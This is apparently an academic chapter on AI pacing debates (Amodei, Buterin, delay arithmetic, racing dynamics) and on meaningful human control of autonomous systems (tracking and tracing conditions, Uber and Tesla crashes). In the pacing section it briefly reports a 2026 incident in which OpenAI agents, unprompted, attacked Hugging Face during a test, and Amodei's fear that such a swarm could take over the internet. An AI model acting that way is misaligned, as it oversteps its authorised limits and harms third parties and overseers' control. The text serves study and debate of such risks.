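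Nations have also rejected new technologies. The United States Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and no airline has carried passengers faster than sound since Concorde's last flight in 2003. Winner quotes an enthusiast who had been certain that the world would have supersonic airliners and then "Super SST's", because mankind would never settle for the Boeing 747. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments in genetic engineering. The next year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The authorities relaxed these rules as the dangers proved smaller than many had feared, which makes them a good example of what Collingridge meant by a correctable decision.

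These cases are enough to refute Ellul's claim that nobody can check technology. They are weaker evidence that a ban on advanced AI would hold, because most of the refusals required only modest sacrifices. Supersonic airliners were noisy and lost money, and the biologists gave up very little by waiting. A government that stops building AI may think it is giving wealth and military power to a rival that continues.

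Biological weapons are a closer comparison, and Joy used them as his model. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned them but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme for years. Advanced chips should be easier to track than germs, since few factories can make them and the data centres that house them use a lot of electricity, but no treaty has yet tested this.

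## Qualified optimism: progress on condition of human control

A ban on a technology gives up its benefits together with its dangers. Qualified optimists want to avoid that loss, and their middle view does well in opinion polls. The argument has four steps:

1. Advanced technology can do great good, and people suffer and die while they wait for it.
2. The amount of harm it does is not fixed. It depends on how people build, use and govern it.
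3. People can limit the harm only while they are able to direct, correct and stop the technology.
4. So people should go on developing it where their control keeps pace with its power, and slow down or stop where it doesn't.

Steam power is a good example. In 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state continued to allow steam engines but made rules for building and inspecting boilers. Other states did the same, and explosions became much rarer.

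Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defends the second step for AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He recalls that when he entered the field, some people thought of building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, which seems fair. Care may not be enough to make AI safe, even though carelessness surely makes it more dangerous. Engineers could find out why boilers burst, and enough people survived each explosion to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that either would be true of superintelligent AI. Someone who agrees with them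 can accept all four steps and still conclude that development should stop.

### Danaher's modest optimism

Danaher ends his analysis of techno-optimism by giving up the strong versions and defending a modest one based on human agency. He claims that people have the power to make the good prevail through technology, provided they create and maintain good institutions for finding, selecting and applying ideas. He doesn't predict that technology will have this effect.

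Optimism is more credible with this condition attached, because it avoids two of the criticisms that weakened the utopians' case. The first is that machines are not enough by themselves. A qualified optimist agrees, and asks for good institutions as well. The second is that nobody can reliably forecast particular inventions. She doesn't have to, since she only needs to think that people can get better at choosing among the inventions that appear. The economist Paul Romer draws a similar contrast between a child who waits for presents and a child who plans to build a treehouse. The second child knows that she needs wood, nails and some friends, though she may never get her treehouse.

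Danaher also argues that hope can help to bring about what people hope for. Suppose a village of 100 households needs a flood wall, and building it takes the labour of 60. Each household will work if it expects enough others to turn up, since otherwise its effort is wasted. The wall will then be built if everyone expects the project to succeed, but not if everyone expects it to fail, even if the river, the tools and the villagers' generosity are the same in both cases. Safety agreements between companies or countries often have this structure, because an agreement is worth much more to each member if the others keep it.

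Danaher's argument has limits. A utopian's near certainty can do as much damage as despair, because people who are sure that progress will come without them may not work for it. Hope is also not enough, and someone still has to assess the risks. The argument is a reason to work at controlling technology, not to relax safety tests. It is also compatible with pessimism, since a pessimist can agree that people have the power to build good institutions and still expect that they won't.

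### What to speed up and what to slow down

Qualified optimists disagree about what to do with this power. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, wants people to be more selective about which technologies they accelerate. According to Fortune (2023), he wrote the 10,000-word *My techno-optimism* in response to Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology is usually very harmful, but he thinks AI is different enough from other technologies to deserve unusual care. BeInCrypto's *Vitalik Cautions Over AI Totalitarian Future, Offers Alternative Approach* summarizes his proposal as accelerating technologies that make people safer and more resilient while slowing the risky ones. He calls it "d/acc", where "acc" is short for acceleration and the "d", as Unchained quotes him, can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential.

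Buterin's examples of defensive technologies include better vaccines, indoor air filters and more secure software. If every office filtered viruses out of its air, an engineered virus would spread less easily no matter who released it, and nobody would have to decide in advance which laboratories to trust. Buterin values this because he objects to plans for saving the world that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". Investors have taken some interest. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin, advertised a programme that covers the living expenses of defensive start-ups' founders for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

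But many technologies are useful for both defence and attack. A program that finds flaws in software helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them, and who gains more may depend on who has it first. Defences might also fail against a system much more capable than the people who designed them. Buterin's follow-up, *Vitalik's new article* (2025), therefore considers stronger measures in case defence is not enough. One is to design the world's most powerful AI chips so that international bodies could switch off most of them for a year or two.

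Amodei is mainly concerned with the speed of a single technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing the improvement of the most advanced models. AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their own successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand them. He was also alarmed by an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, in the middle of a test, attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone having told them to. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposes three steps:

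- Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models a rich source of evidence about these dangers, and believes that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is his main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the lessons won't carry over to much stronger systems. If they are right, two years of study would reduce the risk much less than he hopes.

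The employees of AI companies who signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for less than Amodei later did. The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total soon passed 1,200. They want the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. People who disagree about whether AI development is going too fast can therefore agree on the request, which thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers one reason so many could sign.

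The letter's signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, according to a count reproduced by thezvi that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. They included chief scientists and company founders. Employees who didn't sign may still agree, but the letter can't show that most people in the industry want brakes. Some politicians soon wanted more than brakes. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws told the companies that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, according to the New York State Assembly (2026).

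### The arithmetic of delay

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much benefit is lost by waiting and how much the risk falls. Suppose, for illustration, that AI will bring 100 years of benefit if all goes well, but carries a 10% risk of losing everything. Going ahead now gives 0.90 × 100, or 90 years of benefit on average. A two-year delay leaves only 98 years to enjoy, but may also lower the risk. If it lowers the risk by *r*, the average benefit is (0.90 + *r*) × 98 years, which is more than 90 when *r* is above about 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it brings the risk down from 10% to about 8%.

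Now suppose that only 40 years are at stake. Going ahead is worth 36 years and waiting is worth (0.90 + *r*) × 38, so the delay has to cut the risk by about 4.7 points, which is nearly half of it. In general, with a risk *p*, a delay of *d* years and *T* years at stake, a delay pays if

*r* > (1 − *p*) × *d* / (*T* − *d*).

For a 10% risk and a two-year delay, the formula gives these results:

| Years at stake | Cut in risk at which the delay breaks even |
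|---|---|
| 20 | 10 points (the whole risk) |
| 40 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.18 points |

When fewer than 20 years are at stake, even a delay that made AI perfectly safe would not be worthwhile. A seriously ill seventy-year-old who thinks only of her own life is in that position and has good reason to be impatient. Amodei knows this because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The third row might apply to her grandchildren. For people who care equally about all future generations, the stakes are beyond the table's last row. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that, on a view that adds up everyone's welfare, cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

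This creates a problem for techno-utopians. Andreessen condemns delay by counting the people who will die in the next few years, but the future he describes has 50 billion people and settled planets. That puts him near the bottom of the table, where a very small reduction in risk would justify waiting. He can avoid this conclusion only by denying that there is much risk or that a delay would reduce it.

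The camps differ in their estimates of the risk as well as in their time horizons. With 100 years at stake, a ten-year delay breaks even for someone who puts the risk at 10% only if it removes all of that risk. For someone who puts the risk at 50%, removing 6 of those 50 percentage points would be more than enough. Pessimists who want a long halt usually have both a long horizon and a high estimate of the risk.

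The calculation also omits that people already have lives worth living, which a catastrophe would destroy. If life without AI is half as good as life with it would be, the two-year delay in the first example needs to cut the risk by only about 0.8 percentage points, because people lose less by waiting and more if things go wrong. But a delay by careful developers might also let careless ones build advanced AI first. In that case, the delay raises the risk and is not worthwhile over any time horizon.

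### Does the condition forbid anything?

Almost anyone building AI would agree to go ahead only while people stay in control, so a critic may suspect that this condition forbids nothing. In a survey of 51 experts cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% thought that AI companies should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Agreeing was easy because they didn't have to say how dangerous is sufficient. Amodei likewise writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he gives no test for when it should conclude this.

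A qualified optimist can reply by saying what people should measure, what result counts as failure, who decides, and what has to stop. *Coordinated Pausing* goes some way towards this. Under its scheme, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause certain work. Other developers would hear of the result and pause similar work, and all would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. Amodei's second essay is also more detailed than his first. He wants regulators to be able to block the training or use of a model whose safety falls short of its abilities. He also proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to help build its successor. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. This wait is short, but it bars everyone at the company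 from using the new model for research on making the next one more capable, while still allowing safety work.

The thresholds have not yet been set. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that Amodei proposes no values for them and would leave them to a qualified agency. This needn't be evasive, since a legislator who wants safe boilers doesn't set the thickness of the steel. A greater worry is that the rules could be clear but unenforceable. thezvi thinks a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that reveals little. He also says that outside evaluators are getting less than the full access companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

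The condition that "control must keep pace" is also ambiguous. It could mean slowing down, as a driver should in fog, or stopping, as a driver should on learning that the bridge ahead may collapse. Amodei mostly means the first, since he says that pacing doesn't require companies to halt training or technical progress. Consistent with this reading, the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models after September, and that Anthropic released two in November. Soares thinks AI is more like the bridge. In his criticism of the employees' letter, which thezvi quotes at length, he says that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a real bridge, he says, the authorities would close it at once.

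Slowing down is enough if people can repair the damage from a failure. If the first failure could be irreparable, they need to decide in advance where to stop, because a company that has already spent billions on a model is badly placed to judge whether it is too dangerous. Qualified optimists who can't describe any system they would refuse to build haven't really set a condition on progress. People who want a ban face a similar problem. Congressman Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), wants to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control", but inspectors would need a way to identify such AI.

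### Can anyone afford to meet it?

Even a precise condition is useless if competition stops people from meeting it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies score the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both slow down, they get 3 each, and if both race, they get 2 each. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down together.

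This doesn't refute qualified optimism. If competition makes control impossible, then by the fourth step of the argument people should slow down or stop, whether or not they will. But a principle that everyone breaks is of little use, so it matters whether the puzzle describes the companies correctly. The puzzle leaves out the possibility that a company that races ahead will be among the victims. Suppose this danger lowers the lone racer's score from 4 to 2.5. Then a company does best by slowing down if its rival does, although it will still race if it expects its rival to race. Like the villagers with their flood wall, each company needs to be confident that the others will cooperate.

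This is why Amodei puts outside evaluators first. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he thinks they could verify that a company is keeping its promises. OpenAI's head Sam Altman soon said his company would admit them too. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, have been working with access to Anthropic's models since mid-October.

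Amodei also thinks that competition can improve safety. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that are easy to copy, but it is harder to believe that it would persuade a company to give up its lead. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He also has money at stake, since Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

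OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they can accept short delays when both held back some training in 2026. Anthropic's latest postponement is at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a lot in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities from the public would not prevent accidents inside the companies, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

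China is a bigger problem for the plan. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind American ones, and he hopes to gain a year or two. If American companies delayed by two years and Chinese companies did not slow down, the lead would cover at most half of the delay. Chinese companies might also slow down if they depend on copying American models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. He also wants China's agreement on safety, and these two aims are in tension. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the September essay an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". President Trump rejected a slowdown too, saying that "whoever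 wins AI wins".

Later in September the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would let them warn each other about an accident, but not check how fast the other is developing AI. The employees who signed the July letter wrote that the world doesn't yet have ways to pace AI development, so they wanted governments to create them.

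## What makes human control meaningful

A company could meet the qualified optimist's condition on paper by putting a person in front of every machine. Suppose one of these people works for an army, and he presses a button whenever a light signals that a weapon has found a target. The weapon won't fire until he presses it, so engineers would say that he is "in the loop", and he does help to cause every attack. But he can't see the target or tell a false signal from a true one, and he has learned only to press the button, so the weapon would attack the same people if a spring pressed it instead.

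The example of the man who presses a button when a light comes on is from the military analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses it to argue that being present, and even being able to intervene, is not enough for control. Someone may be able to influence only the minor parts of a process, or may be able to influence the important parts but overestimate the machine's abilities. Appointing someone to take responsibility doesn't solve the problem either. Some kinds of legal liability require only that a person caused the harm, but criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act, so a court might well refuse to convict the man with the button.

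Campaigners brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into weapons diplomacy to rule out such cases, but they didn't settle what makes control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed an answer, and much of the later debate is about it.

### Harm that nobody can answer for

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a new problem, which he called a responsibility gap. People normally blame a manufacturer for a faulty machine, or an operator for misusing it, because one of them could have predicted what the machine would do and prevented it. But a learning machine may keep changing its behaviour after it leaves the factory. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, neither meets the ordinary conditions for blame.

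Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose badly, and its choices may depend on what it learned after they finished their work. The commander ordered the mission but didn't pick the target. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

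Veluwenkamp (2022) separates two worries in Sparrow's argument. One is that nobody is responsible. The other is that somebody is responsible, but nobody can find out who, perhaps because hundreds of people worked on the machine. A good account of human control should address both.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the older question of what kind of control people need over their own actions to be responsible for them. Some philosophers think responsibility requires a special human power to make decisions that have no ordinary causes. On that view, people might lose responsibility whenever they hand a decision to a machine. Compatibilists think someone can be responsible for a choice that has ordinary causes, as long as she made it in the right way, which leaves room for machines to be among those causes.

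In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a learner in a car with dual controls. She turns right because she wants to. If she had tried anything else, the instructor would have made the car turn right anyway, but he has no need to touch his wheel. She couldn't have made the car go anywhere else, yet she did guide it to the right. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control. Whether a person has it depends on the process that actually led to her action, which they call a mechanism and which must meet two requirements:

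1. **It responds to reasons.** In many circumstances it leads her to recognise the reasons that bear on what she is doing, and in at least some it leads her to act on them. A man with severe agoraphobia may see someone hurt in the street and know that he should help, but his fear keeps him indoors whatever the reasons are.
2. **It is her own.** She sees that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them, and she has good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who has been through brainwashing may respond to reasons very well, but they are the brainwasher's reasons.

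A person who settles an important question by tossing a coin meets the ownership requirement, because she knows what a coin toss is and chose to rely on it. She can't blame the coin for her decision, since the coin is part of how she decided even though it is outside her head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an autonomous machine can likewise be part of the mechanism through which people act. They appeal to philosophers who think that the mind itself extends into notebooks and tools. That claim is controversial, but the account could do without it, because it requires only that people do things by means of machines. The two requirements then apply to a much larger mechanism, which includes the machine, its designers and users, its surroundings and the rules for using it.

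### The tracking condition

Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it follows the facts, as a thermometer follows the temperature. Suppose you watch a tennis final until Federer reaches match point, leave the room, and come back in time to see him win. While you were away, rain stopped play and the broadcaster switched to last year's final, which Federer also won. After you turn the television off, play resumes and he wins this year's final too. You believe with good evidence that he is the champion, and you are right, but you don't know it, because you would still believe he had won if he had lost.

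A weapon that looks for children near a target has to report them if they are there, and only then. Good results alone don't show that a machine meets this requirement. In one experiment, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and did it well, but it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

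Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to be demonstrably responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The system must therefore respond both to the facts and to what they mean to people. A commander has a strong reason not to fire on children, so a weapon that detects children and fires anyway fails the condition. The system needn't be infallible, but people have to decide how reliable it must be for each purpose. The man with the button contributes nothing to tracking, because he would press it no matter what reasons there were against doing so.

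The condition requires the reasons to be human but doesn't specify whose they must be. A car that won't exceed the speed limit responds to the legislature's reasons rather than its passenger's. People can also improve tracking without changing the machine. If a car doesn't handle cyclists well, a city can put cars and cyclists in separate lanes.

A system can be under human control in this sense and still be bad. Suppose a commander knows that her weapon can't tell soldiers from civilians and uses it anyway, because the attack will bring a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because its behavior fits her aims and reasons and she is to blame for the result.

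### The tracing condition

A drunk driver who hits someone may be too drunk to respond to anything, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink, knowing that she would drive. With machines, responsibility can trace back to someone other than the user. Airliners carry systems that steer them away from a collision, and pilots normally defer to these in an emergency but may override them. A pilot should make sure before taking off that her cockpit allows her to do her duty. But she can't inspect everything, so she relies on engineers and mechanics, and if they fail her, the responsibility traces back to them. Designers therefore also have a duty to build systems that users can check.

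The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who meets two requirements at once:

- She understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, or is in a position to understand this.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

The condition requires the same person to understand what the system can do and to accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits very well but think that its use is the army's responsibility. The officers accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together they meet both requirements, but no single person does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that this is a responsibility gap, even though nobody meant any harm.

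Scholars disagree about whether someone must approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. Peter Asaro, a critic of such weapons, says someone must. Mark Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A rule can require a commander to make judgments without giving her the knowledge to make them. The former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon lists what a general would have to judge before each use, including whether the weapon can obey the law in that particular place, whether her staff could deactivate it immediately and whether the enemy could take it over.

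### The Uber crash and misplaced blame

The experimental self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March it hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The United States National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation the next year, as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It reconstructed the last seconds:

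| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software changes its classification several times, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software recognises a bicycle in the car's path and begins a one-second pause before acting |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alarm sounds and the car starts to slow down |
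| 0.02 | The safety driver takes hold of the steering wheel |

The software failed the tracking condition. It detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her previous movement, so it couldn't predict her path.

Uber's car responded to human reasons, but not the most important ones. Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking would have prevented the collision in most versions of the scene. Both decisions had sensible purposes, but they left the safety driver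 to handle sudden emergencies.

The safety driver was part of the system too, and she could have supplied the tracking that the software lacked. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. But the driver was watching a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its drivers. Safety therefore depended on one person paying full attention for hours while almost nothing happened, which people are bad at. She had a brake pedal, so her control was as direct as any driver's, but it wasn't robust.

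The tracing condition probably failed as well. The driver knew that watching the road was her job, but she may not have known which emergencies the software couldn't handle. The engineers were in a better position to know, but they relied on her to deal with those emergencies. Uber's managers could have had both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, but the division that ran the tests had no dedicated safety manager.

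In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year a grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to the accident absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

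A human operator can end up with the blame even if nobody planned it that way. A company gives a machine most of the work and a person the task of catching its mistakes. When she misses one, she is the last person who could have prevented it. Her failure is easy to see, in this case on video, while the company's failures are spread across months of meetings. The law already has offences for careless drivers, but none that applies as easily to a company's careless decision to use one driver instead of two.

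The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Arizona was partly to blame. She broke the company's rules, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. But it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors, and only the driver faced a criminal charge. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, says that simply designating the safety driver as responsible would not satisfy the tracing condition. The person who answers for a system needs training for the role, and the system has to make the role feasible.

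### Near and distant reasons

Uber's car was a prototype, but customers already own cars that switch between a human driver and a machine. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) ask in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* which reasons such a car should respond to. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot drove into a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The crash killed the Tesla's driver, who had ignored several warnings to take the wheel. Tesla argued in its defence that he should have been watching. The car was under his control in a narrow sense, because it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal.

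But the driver wanted both to let the car drive and to arrive alive. Once he stopped paying attention, these reasons conflicted, and the car responded only to the first. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a better car would have detected that he wasn't reacting, slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane.

One account of meaningful human control places reasons on a scale according to how closely they bear on what the machine does. A driver's intention to steer right is very near, while the plan to go home and the wish for an early night behind it are more distant. Laws and social norms are further away still. Distant reasons are usually more complex and take effect through nearer ones. Only the relative order matters, so the scale would work even for a vehicle on Mars that receives each instruction about 14 minutes late. Reasons at different points on the scale also tend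 to come from different people, with drivers' reasons near the close end and governments' near the distant end.

An engineer could use the scale to write a simple policy:

1. Respond to a near reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one.
2. Of the reasons that pass this test, respond to the nearest.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the policy with two drivers. Lucy dislikes her car's autopilot and drives home manually through thick fog. She doesn't see a wreck in her lane, but the car detects it and steers around it because her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John, who is tired, reaches the same wreck on autopilot and tries to accelerate past it. The car disconnects the pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest and help, because the law requires people to help at an accident.

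If this is right, adding automation can increase human control. Lucy's car controls more of the journey than an old car would and serves her purposes better. John's case is harder to welcome because the humans firmly in control of his car are the legislators. The authors say they aren't advocating cars that enforce the duty to rescue, and that engineers could write a policy giving drivers' own reasons more weight.

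The policy has a weakness even for people who want cars to follow rules strictly, because how distant a reason is doesn't determine how important it is. Suppose a child runs out and the car can avoid her only by crossing a solid white line. The intention to swerve is very near and the traffic rule is distant, so the policy seems to forbid swerving. A defender can say that respect for life is more distant still and should override the rule. That gives the right answer, but only because someone has already decided, without help from the scale, which distant reason matters more.

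### The reasons people have and the reasons they ought to have

Veluwenkamp thinks that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also chose the wrong thing for machines to track. Their scale consists mostly of intentions and plans, but people can intend things that they have no good reason to do. He gives the example of Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. That belief and wish together are her motivating reason. If the day is going to be dry, nothing counts in favour of taking the umbrella, so she has no normative reason to take it. A machine that tracks motivating reasons will therefore sometimes act differently from one that tracks normative reasons.

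Veluwenkamp argues for tracking normative reasons, meaning good reasons for acting, because the theory of guidance control requires it. A drug addict who can't stop has motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and knows how to get it, but she lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If meaningful human control is justified by theories like this one, it should require machines to respond to normative reasons too.

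Kozlovski objects by describing a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has very good reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for a car to refuse. Yet if he told it to drive over his neighbour's flower bed in revenge, most people would want it to refuse. One solution is to set moral boundaries in advance. Designers could make the car stay off lawns except in emergencies and ignore passengers' reasons for travelling. This seems sensible, but somebody then has to justify the boundaries, because they determine what the car does in the hard cases.

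The commander with the unlawful weapon is another problem for Veluwenkamp's reading. She is plainly in control of the attack, yet the weapon seems to fail the tracking condition, because it responds to none of the strong reasons the laws of war give her to hold fire. In the theory of guidance control, what matters is what a mechanism is able to respond to, which suggests an answer. A murderer is responsible if he could have recognised the reasons against murder and acted on them. Likewise, the commander and her weapon together could have responded to the law, since she was free not to launch.

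Tracking normative reasons also makes it harder to say who is responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hope that identifying whose reasons a machine follows will show who controls it, but many normative reasons belong to nobody in particular. If I ought to visit my mother because she is my mother, that reason doesn't apply to you, but if I ought to visit her because it would make someone happy, the same reason applies to anyone who could do so. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are of this impersonal kind. If they are right, a car that responds perfectly to moral reasons follows the designer's reasons and the driver's equally, so identifying whose reasons it follows doesn't show which of them should answer for a crash.

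Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Defenders of the account can deny that reasons are impersonal, which would conflict with much of moral philosophy. They can return to motivating reasons and find another justification for the theory. Or they can stop using the tracking condition to assign responsibility and use the tracing condition instead. He prefers the last, which seems to need the least revision, since the tracing condition already requires a person who understands the system and her own responsibility for it.

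### When reasons don't give one answer

Kozlovski raises a problem for both kinds of reason. Sometimes all the relevant reasons, correctly weighed, still don't show that one option is best. He takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between careers in law and as a clarinettist. It may be that neither career is better, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and for most people it wouldn't. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common.

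A machine can't track the balance of reasons to a single answer if the reasons don't support one. Kozlovski imagines an officer responding to a mutiny by unpaid soldiers. The officer could negotiate or punish, and must weigh justice against speed and deterrence against reconciliation. Engineers could give each consideration a number and let a computer add them up, but the precision of the answer would come from the engineers' numbers, not from the situation.

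He thinks the scale of near and distant reasons involves this mistake because it gives each reason a value. That is a little unfair, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they use proximity only to order reasons, not as an absolute value. But ordering reasons by distance doesn't help the officer either, because justice and reconciliation seem about equally distant from any particular decision.

Underdetermination also makes tracing harder. Suppose a computer recommends giving a donated kidney to one patient when there are equally respectable reasons to give it to another. The second patient's family asks the doctor why. She can say that the first patient is younger, but the second has been waiting longer, and she doesn't know why the computer gave age more weight than waiting time. If its designers built in a rule for such cases, they made a moral choice on the hospital's behalf, and she can't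 answer for it unless they tell her what it was.

Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research but describes some possibilities. Designers could replace a vague standard with a more precise one, though the choice of a precise standard would be arbitrary. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that when options are "on a par", people can create a new reason to choose one by committing themselves to it. On that view, a machine should lay out the options and let a person choose. Others want machines to make no recommendation in such cases. If Kozlovski is right about how common these cases are, those machines would often recommend nothing, but a doctor might be better off with a list of trade-offs than with a recommendation she can't defend.

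### Is the purpose responsibility or safety?

Some of these disagreements may persist because people want human control for different purposes. In *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI* (2023), Jovana Davidovic identifies five common purposes, including safety, responsibility and dignity, and argues that they call for different institutions. If a weapon makes fewer mistakes when no human intervenes, an army that cares only about avoiding mistakes should remove the human. Someone who thinks it degrading for a machine to decide who dies will want to keep the human despite the extra mistakes. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that Scott Robbins analyses the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word and considers control meaningful when it lets people both regulate a machine and accept moral responsibility for it. This combines two purposes, and control can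 serve one without serving the other.

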